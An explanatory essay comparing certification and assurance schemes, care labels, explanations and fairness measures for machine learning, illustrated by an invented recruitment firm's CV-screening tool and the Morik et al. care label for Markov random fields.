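# Certification and assurance schemes for machine learning compared with explainable and fair AI

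## What do certification, explanation and fairness tools each try to do?

In machine learning, a computer works out the software's rules from examples, instead of a programmer writing them. Banks use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans and employers to sort job applicants. The rules are usually long lists of numbers, and even the software's developers may struggle to predict how it will treat a new case. Certification, explanation and fairness tools are three responses to that difficulty. In certification, somebody checks the software, or the organisation behind it, against stated requirements and vouches for the result. People use explanation tools (explainable AI, or XAI) to examine how the software arrives at its outputs, and fairness tools to measure how it treats different groups.

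Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Yes we care!* that explainable and fair AI serve knowledgeable users and engineers. They think many other people want to use a learned model the way they use a washing machine, relying on guaranteed properties without studying how it works. They propose a "care label" for machine learning methods to serve this second group.

### A firm buys a screening tool

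A small recruitment firm with no machine learning staff might buy a CV-screening tool from a software company. The tool scores each applicant out of 100 from their CV and shortlists everyone at or above a cut-off. The firm's recruiters then interview from the shortlist, but nobody at the firm can inspect the tool and judge whether it is any good.

The firm is invented, but its position is ordinary enough that the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) offers guidance to such buyers, assuming only a minimal understanding of AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. The legal publisher Chambers, in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, quotes the regulator's key finding that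 many employers who automate recruitment probably let software make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered to talk, so the finding can't be used to estimate a national rate. Still, a firm like the one above may rely on its tool more than its managers realise.

### Method, model, system

A *method* is a learning procedure. Morik and colleagues use the word for a combination of components that performs a machine learning task, such as training or applying a model. A *model* is what the procedure produces from data, and a *system* is the product built around the model.

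The software company might run a standard method on 50,000 old applications marked "hired" or "not hired" to produce a model, which is a set of numerical weights that turn the features of a CV into a score. It then adds a cut-off score, a screen for the recruiters and a program that extracts text from uploaded files. The whole package is the system, and this is what the firm buys.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between models and systems in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. A model is therefore never a system by itself, because it cannot take input from its surroundings or act on them. They wrote these definitions for neural networks, but the distinction also applies to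 simpler models without much difficulty.

Official usage is much less consistent. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They traced most of the official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose successive definitions made the distinction between the two less clear. Courts have still had to distinguish them. In a Chinese case about the chatbot application AlienChat, the court held the application's developers responsible for obscene output, rather than the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had led it to produce that output.

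If the software company raises the recruitment firm's cut-off from 60 to 70, different people lose their chance of an interview even though the model has not changed, so a check on the model alone would miss the effect.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines two more terms from the EU's AI Act. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. So the software company is the provider and the recruitment firm is the deployer. The applicants, to whom the scores matter most, are neither.

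### Who does the checking

The vocabulary of certification is much older than its use for AI. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain it, and their *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the current version. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements, where a requirement is any stated need or expectation. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, to mean demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems.

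The vocabulary sorts checks by who performs them:

- In a first-party check, the organisation that provides the thing checks it. The software company tests its own tool. If it hires a consultant and controls the work, the check is still first-party.
- In a second-party check, somebody with a user's interest does the work, such as a purchaser or a consumer organisation. The recruitment firm, or a consultant working for it, tries the tool on old CVs before paying.
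- In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

In the strict sense, *certification* is the statement a third party issues after deciding that the requirements have been met. ISO/IEC calls a provider's statement about its own product a "declaration". Writers on AI use these terms more loosely. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), for instance, uses "self-certification" for an assessment that involves no outside body. In *accreditation*, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent and impartial.

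It is easy to mistake who did the checking. In one of the UK government's illustrative cases, a supplier of interview-transcription software advertises 97% accuracy for native English speakers. The buyer's benchmark, based on human transcribers, is 90%. The supplier agrees to test the software on recordings of native and non-native speakers, it reaches 95%, and the buyer goes ahead. Although the buyer set the benchmark, this was a first-party check under the ISO/IEC definitions because the supplier ran the test.

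AI auditors also use the same labels with other meanings. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call an audit second-party when the developer has contracted the auditor, and reserve "third-party" for people who have no contract with the developer, such as journalists, academics and regulators. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) stays closer to the ISO/IEC usage. It uses "second-party" for audits by a contractual counterparty, such as a public body buying software, or by someone the counterparty hires. If the software company pays an auditing firm to examine its tool, Hartmann and colleagues would call the audit second-party. In ISO/IEC terms it could be third-party if the auditor is independent, or first-party if the software company controls the work. A recruitment firm that reads "third-party audited" in a brochure therefore has to ask who paid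 the auditor and who controlled the work.

*Assurance* is the broadest of these terms. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The word comes from accountancy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a financial audit checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, while assurance also examines how they were produced. The paper applies this distinction to AI, using "audit" for an evaluation of a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for the evaluation of both outcomes and process throughout the system's life, including audits. It acknowledges that other writers use "audit" for all of this.

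*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines two plainer terms that are useful in any of these procedures. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim is true, and *evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Checking the 97% in the advertisement would be verification, while finding out how well the screening tool handles the CVs the recruitment firm actually receives would be evaluation. The firm probably needs the evaluation more.

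### Two things called a certificate

So far, "certificate" has meant an institution's statement about a product. Computer scientists also use the word for a mathematical proof that a model has a certain property. They produce such proofs by *formal verification*, which has little in common with the paperwork of a certification body.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, set the two side by side, using software that invests people's money. One property that a bank might want is that every customer who dislikes risk gets a low-risk portfolio:

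$$\forall x:\ \text{RiskAverse}(x) \rightarrow \text{LowRisk}(f(x))$$

Here $x$ stands for a customer's answers, $f(x)$ for the portfolio that the model recommends, and $\forall x$ for "whatever the answers are". An engineer writes both the model and the property as logical formulas and gives them to a program called a solver. The solver either proves that the property holds for all possible inputs or returns a counterexample, which is a set of answers for which the property fails. Ordinary testing cannot prove that the property holds for all inputs, because a model that satisfies it for ten thousand tested customers may still violate it for the next one.

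The CV tool could have a proof of the same kind. Write $x \sim x'$ for two CVs that are identical except for the applicant's first name. The property is then

$$\forall x, x':\ x \sim x' \rightarrow f(x) = f(x')$$

or, in words, changing the first name never changes the score. That is a real guarantee, and a narrow one. It leaves open whether the model picks up an applicant's sex from the name of a school or a sports club, whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job, and whether the program that reads the files garbles half of them before the model sees anything.

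Tausch and colleagues write that certification claims certain characteristics while verification proves them. This seems to slightly understate what certification involves, since a certifying body bases its conclusion on evidence, which can include a formal proof. DSIT lists formal verification as one of several assurance techniques. But someone who accepts a proof relies on the mathematics and the choice of property, while someone who accepts a certificate relies on the institution that issued it, including how thoroughly it checked and what it checked for.

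### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have, while trustworthiness is a property of the system and of how people use it. DSIT adds a third term, *justified trust*, for cases where people trust a system because of reliable evidence.

A user's trust in a tool may not match the tool's trustworthiness. The firm's director may rely on the tool because the supplier's website shows a badge, even though the tool ranks applicants hardly better than chance. Psychologists call this overtrust. Recruiters may also ignore an excellent tool, which is undertrust. The goal is *calibrated* trust, which matches how reliable the system is. Tausch and colleagues explain that a user cannot observe trustworthiness directly and instead forms an impression from cues, such as an accuracy figure or a seal. They add that explanations can help but leave the user with the burden of judging correctly.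 A certificate takes far less effort to use, which also makes it harder for the user to notice when it is worth little.

### What the firm would receive

Suppose now that the recruitment firm asks its supplier for all three.

**A certificate** is a one- or two-page statement by an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes the purpose as letting governments, businesses and the public trust that a system has met agreed thresholds. The certificate names the product and version, the requirements checked, the date and the scope. If a firm's CV-screening tool is certified for English-language CVs for office jobs, for example, the certificate doesn't cover using it to screen warehouse staff. The certifying body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate, and ISO/IEC notes that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee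 by itself. The firm should also check what was certified, since some certificates cover how the supplier manages its work and don't assess the tool.

**An explanation** concerns a single applicant, whom the tool scored at 54 against a cut-off of 60. One common format starts from the average score and lists what moved this applicant away from it. In this invented example, the average is 62, a fourteen-month gap in employment took off 9 points, the absence of a particular software package took off 5, and a degree added 6. The firm can now say why the tool rejected this person, but a recruiter still has to decide whether the 9-point deduction was justified, perhaps after learning that the applicant was on parental leave.

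**A table of selection rates** covers everyone who applied. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who reach the shortlist. Again with invented numbers:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The firm can use this table to check whether the tool shortlists some groups less often than others. It shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men. The table doesn't include the reason for the gap, and the rates alone are not enough to determine whether it is unfair.

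A firm without technical staff can still act on such a result. In another of the UK government's illustrative cases, a buyer asks the supplier of a CV-scoring system for a bias audit, a check for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs. The audit covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and the results suggest that the system may put disabled and neurodivergent applicants at a disadvantage. The buyer still buys the system, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, and the supplier promises a new audit every six months. This arrangement is sensible, but it obviously doesn't protect applicants who prefer not to declare a disability, because the system still scores them.

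All three documents can be accurate and still support different conclusions. The certificate may be valid because the requirements did not cover selection rates. The explanation may be reasonable for the one applicant it concerns, while employment gaps, which are more common among women, produce much of the difference in the table.

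## Who needs which kind of information about a machine learning system?

How useful these documents are depends on what the reader has to decide. A recruiter wondering whether to overrule a score of 54 gets no help from a certificate, and a director choosing between three suppliers gets little from the explanation of a single rejection. For the CV-screening tool, the people with decisions to make are roughly these:

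| Who | Decision | Information that helps | Time and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which method and data to use, and whether the model is ready | Test results, theory about the method, explanations that expose faults | Weeks or months; expert |
| Application engineer, who builds the model into the product | Whether the model suits the product, and how to handle its weaknesses | Documented accuracy, limits, known biases and computing needs | Days; technically skilled |
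| Domain expert, here an experienced recruiter | Whether to follow the score for one applicant | Main reasons for the score, and how often the tool errs on similar CVs | Minutes per case; knows the job, not the model |
| Non-expert deployer, here the firm's director | Whether to buy the tool, and for which jobs | Checked properties, conditions of use, error rates by group | Hours; no machine learning skill |
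| Person affected, here an applicant | Whether to accept a rejection, contest it or apply again | The data the tool used, the main reasons, a way to reach a human reviewer | Little time or technical skill, but knows their own history |
| Auditor | Whether the system meets the requirements | Documentation, logs, access for testing | Days or weeks; paid expert |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, restrict or penalise | Audit reports, complaints, records of incidents | Expert staff, but many systems to watch |

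The times are rough, and in a small firm one person may fill two of the rows.

A shortage of time and skill affects both how much people read about a system and how they judge it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) draws on communication research which predicts that people without the motivation or ability to examine information closely will tend to rely on cues, such as a familiar name or a professional-looking page. It also cites studies in which technically sound explanations led people to trust an AI system too much, with novices among the most vulnerable. Giving the director the developer's explanations could therefore make her choice worse.

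### Customers who won't study the model

Morik and colleagues base their argument for care labels on this difference in effort. They see explainable AI as suited to companies whose employees know machine learning well, and focus on people who never deal with the system or its developers. For example, a bank's money-laundering checks affect customers who never see the software, and patients assume that somebody approved a diagnostic method through a valid procedure.

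Morik and colleagues call users who want guarantees instead of explanations "customers". Much of what a customer might want to know already exists as theory, such as how a method's running time grows with the amount of data, or whether its results are exact. But these findings are scattered across decades of publications, and it takes years of study to find and understand them. They want experts to do that work once and condense the findings into a label with grades and symbols.

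Morik and colleagues doubt that better explanations could do the same job. Decision trees, which work like a flowchart of questions, quickly become too complex to grasp intuitively as they get deeper, despite their reputation for being easy to understand. Statistics confuse people even in plain language. The researchers also note that Google's *model cards* and IBM's *fact sheets*, which are short documents describing a model's performance and intended use, don't show whether the software has the properties that the theory behind its method guarantees.

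The argument that somebody else has to do the checking is convincing, because a director with an afternoon to spare won't learn statistics. The argument is weaker on what the checking should cover. Morik and colleagues deliberately keep accuracy out of the label's grades because, as they correctly say, it depends on the data and no method is best for every problem. But the director mainly wants to know whether the tool picks good candidates, and she can't learn that from a label for the method. The word "customer" also covers people in very different positions, since someone who buys a washing machine usually uses it for their own clothes, while the director buys a screening tool whose results affect the applicants.

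### Sixteen practitioners look at a label

Morik and colleagues tested software in 2022, but not whether customers could use the labels. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about a related design. They showed each person two labels modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances. Each label rated a trained image-recognition model on properties such as accuracy, robustness and energy use, with a colour for each property and an overall grade.

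The interviewers then showed other descriptions of one of the two models, including its research paper, a model card, a blog article, software documentation and an online table of results. They also showed an IBM fact sheet for a different model, because IBM publishes fact sheets only for its own products.

Interviewees liked the label because it was quick to read. One software developer said all the other formats took too long to read, and another found the label the easiest to understand. But several people would still go to the paper when they needed more detail. One researcher wanted to keep all the formats because they suit different readers, with papers for scientists, fact sheets and model cards for developers, and blogs for users. This roughly matches the table above and suggests that a label works best as an introduction to the longer documents.

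The label also confused people, including some with technical jobs. "Robustness" meant resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input, but one interviewee took it to mean that the model "hallucinates very little". Fischer and colleagues counted 18 comments showing confusion about robustness and 15 about accuracy. Another 20 concerned how the separate ratings combined into one grade. A cloud engineer asked what a green rating meant for him. Because these are counts of comments, not people, they give no error rate, but they do show that people can recognize a label's format without understanding its content. One developer called the label very consumer-friendly and compared it to shopping for a washing machine, but later said that people without machine learning knowledge probably wouldn't really understand it.

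The study provides little evidence about such people. By their own assessment, the interviewees were three experts, eight engineers, four users of ready-made AI services and one beginner, a 21-year-old student. The application form offered a "novice" category, but no one who applied chose it. The researchers had made the labels themselves and recruited largely through their own networks, and five interviewees had previously worked with at least one of them. So the interviews support the claim that labels help practitioners compare models and talk to colleagues. They don't show whether a label would help the recruitment firm's director, and the engineers' trouble with "robustness" suggests it might not.

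Labels may also influence what people care about. Interviewees seemed to give energy use more weight after seeing labels that displayed it than when they had described their work earlier. Fischer and colleagues welcome this as a nudge towards sustainability. For a CV-screening tool, this effect could be a drawback, since a buyer might compare two products on power consumption when their labels leave out how they treat women and men.

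Interviewees disagreed about who should issue labels. The most popular idea was an independent third party, but people struggled to name a suitable one, and nearly half worried about bias or manipulation. One thought an authority could take bribes, and another recalled companies gaming organic food labels. Some wanted a central body so that companies couldn't invent their own labels. Others were comfortable with self-certification as long as the labelling software was open, because anyone could check the result. Open software would reassure the expert who can rerun the test, but the director would still need to trust somebody who had.

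### Trust in an authority

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) offer a theory of where that trust could come from. Most research on trust in AI is about a user who assesses a particular system and then decides whether to rely on it. Knowles and Richards argue that this doesn't describe the general public. Members of the public often don't know that they are dealing with AI, they lack the expertise to assess it, and even with that expertise they would face too many systems to assess. They also rarely have a choice, since the applicant doesn't decide whether the screening tool is used and the supplier won't lose a sale if she distrusts it.

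According to Knowles and Richards, people in this position can only trust or distrust AI as an institution, by which they mean the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around it. They take this idea from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. A hospital patient can trust a doctor without examining their competence because the white coat is a recognised sign, the profession has norms, and somebody has the power to punish doctors who break them. Knowles and Richards think all three elements are underdeveloped in AI. The field has published many ethical principles but lacks agreed signs that a system meets them and expert auditors with the power to act when a system doesn't.

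They would fill this gap with documentation. Developers would record facts about a system's purpose, data and tests in a form that outside auditors could check. The auditors would compare those facts with legal and ethical requirements and build up precedents, something like case law. The public would not have to read the documents, but would need to know that someone competent had access to them and the authority to act on them.

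In Knowles and Richards' account, explanations have no direct role in public trust. Explanations can help an auditor understand a system, and Knowles and Richards think a system shouldn't be used in decisions at all if nobody can explain it to the relevant experts. But they suggest that explaining systems to the public could erode trust, because it implies that ordinary people have to check the technology for themselves.

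Morik and colleagues also think laypeople should not have to study models, but they expect customers to read a label and compare products. Knowles and Richards put more weight on who vouches for the label. They think a certificate can help if it reflects a genuine audit, but that a multitude of self-certifications damages trust. They also distinguish components from systems. An engineer who builds a biased model into a product needs to know about the bias to compensate for it, while the person affected by the product is concerned with the product as a whole. A good label for a component would therefore not be enough for the applicant, even if she could read it.

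This theory seems more plausible than the idea that millions of people will assess AI systems one by one, but Knowles and Richards did not test whether public explanations reduce trust. The theory also depends on enforcement that people can see. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, in July 2026 only a handful of EU countries had notified the European Commission of the contact point for their AI supervisors, almost a year after the deadline for appointing the authorities. An applicant in one of the other countries would have had good reason to doubt that anyone was enforcing the rules.

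### What a rejected applicant needs

The obvious objection to both arguments is that even a well-documented, audited tool that is right about 95% of applicants is wrong about the other 5%. An applicant with a score of 54 may be one of them, and she needs information about her own case to get the decision reversed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes of explanation that help clarify this objection. *Justification* concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, for the whole population. *Recourse* tells a person what to change to get a better result next time. *Contestability* gives a person enough information to demand that a decision already made be revoked. For questions about a model's reliability, Huang and Grote accept a division of labour much like that of Knowles and Richards, in which experts produce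 the evidence and the public receives assurance that it exists. Contesting a decision is different because the person affected has to find the error. Labels and audits mostly serve justification, and they can do that well without helping that person contest the decision.

The usual explanations may not help her much either. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "with one more internship, you would have reached the interview". She can use that to plan for next year, but it doesn't show whether this year's rejection was a mistake.

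Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the problem precise. In terms of the CV tool, let $y=1$ if the applicant would do the job well and $y=0$ if not. Let $x$ be the true facts about her that the tool is supposed to consider, and let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with those facts would do well. The employer accepts some risk of error by choosing a threshold $\tau$. By its own standard, the correct decision on those facts is

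$$d(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ p(x) > \tau, \ \text{ and } \ 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where 1 means "shortlist". The tool knows neither $p$ nor, for certain, $x$. It works with an estimate $\hat p$ and with recorded facts $\tilde x$, so the actual decision is

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau, \ \text{ and } \ 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq d(x)$, the employer has misjudged what the facts about the applicant justify. If $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq y$, it has misjudged the applicant herself, which gives her a stronger case. An explanation might show that extra experience lowers scores like hers. That looks wrong and suggests that $\hat p$ is faulty somewhere near her case, but Freiesleben and colleagues show that it does not establish that her own rejection was wrong.

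They identify three kinds of evidence that would give the employer reason to reverse the decision. The first is an error in $\tilde x$ whose correction lifts her above the cut-off, such as a fourteen-month employment gap that the program reading the files recorded mistakenly. The second is *predictive multiplicity*, where other models equally well supported by data and theory would shortlist her, so her rejection depends on an arbitrary choice of model. The third is a relevant fact that the tool never considered and that would overturn the result, perhaps that she has already done the same job successfully for another employer.

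The applicant is well placed to spot the false gap if someone shows her what the tool recorded, and she is also the person most likely to supply the neglected fact. But she can't train rival models, so evidence of multiplicity would have to come from the provider, an auditor or a researcher with access to the data. The objection is therefore right that an affected person needs more than assurance, but it gives much less reason to think she needs to understand the model's inner workings.

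Knowles and Richards partly anticipate this. They say that the public should be able to challenge AI, and they welcome lawsuits as a way of developing norms. They think documentation of who judged a system good enough, and why, would support such challenges better than a simplified account of how the model works. This documentation would probably help a lawyer or a campaign group challenge the tool as a whole, but an applicant whose CV was misread needs her own record and someone with the power to correct it. Care labels would help her even less, because they describe a method and its implementation rather than individual decisions.

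### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats the buyer and the applicant as separate audiences. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers of high-risk systems must supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that deployers can understand. They must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, foreseeable risks, and the human oversight and maintenance it needs. "When appropriate", they must also describe how it performs for particular groups of people. The table lists most of this information for a non-expert deployer, and none of it concerns an individual applicant.

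The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes the explanation an applicant can request. This right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses such as employment. A person can ask the deployer for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to disclose the model's internal workings.

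An older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, comes closer to what the applicant with the misread CV needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a right to an account of how a person's data led to the result, in enough detail for the person to check and contest the result. It also repeats a warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that an accurate list of influences on a score is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything.

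The GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only decisions that software makes alone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. If the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation, the provision doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such condition, so it could cover a recruiter who considers the tool's score and then decides for herself. An AlgoSoc commentary on the Act explains that the new right matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

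The two articles of the AI Act also depend on each other. The recruitment firm has to explain its decisions to applicants, but it can't inspect the tool, so it relies on the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires these to cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, though only "where applicable". If the instructions lack detail, the firm's explanation will too. The Act also doesn't guarantee that anyone at the firm can interpret the instructions. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the 2026 amendments weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to support its development.

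The timing makes this harder. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 13 applies to recruitment tools and other Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Applicants may therefore be able to demand explanations sixteen months before providers have to give deployers the information behind them. This is uncertain because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk also don't apply to recruitment tools until December 2027.

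## How does a care label certify a machine learning method?

The AI Act lists what a provider's instructions must contain but does not prescribe their layout. The care label that Morik and colleagues propose has a fixed layout and is about the size of an index card. It covers a learning method and one program that implements it, and uses colours and symbols to convey most of the information.

### Two segments

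The upper part of the label, the *theory segment*, summarises what experts know about the method in theory, regardless of the software or computer that runs it. The lower part, the *implementation segment*, records the results of running a particular program on a particular machine. Morik and colleagues compare this to refrigerators, which all keep food cool but differ by brand in noise and power consumption. One theory segment can therefore go with many implementation segments.

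The theory segment grades the method in five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Whether the method produces a variety of useful outputs | It gives a measure of its own uncertainty that people can interpret |
| Usability | How easy the method is to set up | The user has no settings to choose before training |
| Reliability | How firmly theory supports the results | The results are theoretically exact |
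| Runtime | How computing time grows with the data | Time grows at worst with the square of the number of input features |
| Memory | How memory use grows with the data | A similar limit for memory |

Experts assess each method by answering yes-or-no questions, which serve as the criteria. A method earns an A if it meets all or most of the criteria in a category, a B if it meets the majority, a C if it meets less than half, and a D if it meets very few or none. The grades also involve judgement, since significant drawbacks can lower a method with many positive properties to a C and one with only a few to a D. For runtime and memory, the grade depends on how steeply the method's requirements grow.

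The answers and grades go into a database, which Morik and colleagues want the research community to maintain and extend. The label can also include badges, small pictures that mark rare and useful properties, such as the ability to work with a continuous stream of data.

The care label does not grade accuracy because accuracy depends on the data. Morik and colleagues base this on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method performs well on every problem. The theorem does not rule out grading a trained model's accuracy on a known task, where it can be measured.

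Most methods consist of interchangeable components. Experts grade each component once, and software combines the grades by letting the worst one win. If the letters A to D stand for the numbers 1 to 4, and $g_{c,k}$ is the grade of component $k$ in category $c$, the complete method gets

$$G_c = \max_k\, g_{c,k}$$

A component with no bearing on a category is neutral and drops out of the calculation. Experts can also overrule the result.

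### A worked example

Morik and colleagues tried the scheme on *Markov random fields*, which are models of how many quantities vary together. One use is filling gaps in satellite images. Each pixel is a variable, and the model connects neighbouring pixels because they usually resemble each other. If a cloud hides a pixel, the model can estimate its value from the pixels around it. The probability of a complete image $x$ is

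$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{C}\psi_C(x_C)$$

where $C$ runs over groups of directly connected pixels, and $\psi_C$ is a number that is large when the values in a group fit together well. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Nobody can compute it by listing the images, because even a 14 × 14 grid of black or white pixels has $2^{196}$ of them, or roughly $10^{59}$.

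An *inference algorithm* finds the probabilities without such a list. Morik and colleagues compared two:

- The *junction tree* algorithm collects the variables into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and adds up probabilities cluster by cluster. Its results are exact. But it needs a table of every combination of values within a cluster, and for an $n \times n$ grid of two-valued variables the largest table has about $2^{n+1}$ entries. That makes 32,768 entries for a 14 × 14 grid, and the number doubles each time the grid grows by one row and one column.
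- *Loopy belief propagation* works with pairs of neighbours. It repeatedly calculates what the likely values of one variable imply for the next, until the numbers settle. If the connections form loops, the same evidence can come back round and count twice. The results are therefore approximate, and in general there is no known limit on the error.

The full method also needs a loss function, which measures how badly the model fits the data, and an optimiser, which improves the fit step by step. The experts gave these grades, with a dash for neutral:

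| Component | Expressivity | Usability | Reliability | Runtime | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov random field | A | B | A | – | B |
| Loss function (likelihood) | – | – | A | – | – |
| Optimiser (gradient descent) | – | A | A | A | A |
| Loopy belief propagation | – | C | D | B | A |
| Junction tree | – | A | A | D | D |

The Markov random field gets a B for usability because the user has to know or estimate which variables to connect. Loopy belief propagation gets a C because the user has to decide when it should stop, and running it for longer doesn't necessarily help.

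With loopy belief propagation, the usability grades are B, A and C, so the method gets the lowest, a C. The reliability grades are three As and a D, which give a D. The runtime grades, A and B, give a B, as do the memory grades, B, A and A. Only the Markov random field has a grade for expressivity, an A. The finished label therefore shows A for expressivity, C for usability, D for reliability, and B for both runtime and memory.

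With the junction tree, the usability grades become B, A and A, which combine to a B, and all four reliability grades are A. Runtime and memory both fall to D because the junction tree itself has a D in each. The full label is A, B, A, D, D.

Someone who knows neither algorithm can now see that one is exact but slow, and the other is fast but has no guarantees. To use this information, though, they must already know they want a Markov random field.

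### Testing the program

A program can violate its method's theoretical guarantees, for example because of a bug. The implementation segment therefore reports the results of *bound checks*, which are software tests of whether the program meets those guarantees. Morik and colleagues built a prototype "certification suite" to run these checks and applied it to pxpy, a software library that contains both inference algorithms. They generated artificial data from probability distributions they chose, so they knew the right answers in advance.

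For reliability they ran two checks. The *distribution recovery check* gives the program the true parameters and compares the probabilities it computes, $\hat\mu$, with the true ones, $\mu^*$. It measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(\mu^*\,\|\,\hat\mu) = \sum_v \mu^*(v)\,\log\frac{\mu^*(v)}{\hat\mu(v)}$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The program passes if the largest gap anywhere in the graph stays below a threshold. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021), in *The Care Label Concept*, a companion paper, give the threshold as 10e-3, or 0.01. Suppose the true probability of a black pixel is 50%. A program that computes 55% has a divergence of about 0.005 and passes, while one that computes 60% has about 0.02 and fails.

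The *convergence check* tests whether training finishes properly. The suite trains the model on the artificial data and checks whether the gradient, the slope that the optimiser follows, is nearly zero.

The junction tree program passed both checks. Loopy belief propagation failed on most data sets, though it passed on some, so it didn't receive the tick for reliability. These failures are good evidence that the D for reliability reflects a real weakness. The junction tree's pass is harder to interpret, because the 2021 paper also uses the junction tree algorithm to compute the true probabilities. If the same library produced both sets of results, the check would miss any bug that affected both.

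The complexity check concerns time and memory. The suite runs the program on grids from 2 × 2 to 15 × 15 and fits several types of curve to the measurements, such as linear, quadratic and exponential ones. In the 2021 version, it chooses

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F}\ \min_\theta\ \left\{\sum_i \big(y_i - f(n_i,\theta)\big)^2 + \lambda R(\theta)\right\}$$

where $y_i$ is the time or memory measured at size $n_i$, $\mathcal F$ is the set of curve types, $\theta$ holds the numbers that fix a curve's exact shape, and $\lambda R(\theta)$ is a penalty on those numbers. The program passes if the best type of curve matches the one that theory predicts. Both programs passed for time and for memory. Tests on small grids can't prove how a program behaves on very large ones, but they can expose code that is much less efficient than it should be.

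A tick can easily mislead a reader. For example, the junction tree has a D and a tick for runtime, which together mean that the program is as slow as theory predicts.

Finally, the suite measured what each program used on a 14 × 14 grid, on one workstation, over ten repetitions:

| | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.86 seconds | 599.84 microseconds |
| Memory | 157.28 MB | 76.99 MB |
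| Energy | 416.88 watt-seconds | 20.63 milliwatt-seconds |

The exact algorithm took about 16,000 times as long as the other method and used about 20,000 times as much energy. It needed only about twice the memory, although its memory grade is D and the other method's is B. The grades describe how resource use grows with the size of the job, so they can be a poor guide to how much a job of a particular size will use.

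### How much the grades can bear

Ten experts set the component grades by majority vote, and Morik and colleagues resolved ties in the method's favour. Some grades depend little on opinion, such as those based on the mathematical fact that the junction tree is exact. Whether an awkward stopping rule deserves a C or a B for usability is a matter of taste. The label doesn't show whether a grade was unanimous or opposed by half the experts.

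The worst-grade rule suits reliability, because a single approximate component makes the whole result approximate. It suits usability less well, because three slightly awkward components may be harder to use together than any one of them alone, but the rule gives the combination only the grade of its worst component.

The reason for leaving out accuracy also applies to some of the remaining grades, because runtime, memory use and reliability can depend on the data too. If the connections between variables form a tree, with no loops, loopy belief propagation is exact and the junction tree needs little time or memory. All three Ds on the two labels would then be misleading. Morik and colleagues acknowledge that the junction tree may be practical when there are few connections, but a customer who reads only the grades won't learn this.

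Extending the scheme also takes a lot of work, because experts have to fill the database and write the checks by hand. The 2022 paper covers only Markov random fields and leaves even closely related methods for later. Morik and colleagues hope that software will one day generate the tests from published papers, but they call this a very long-term prospect.
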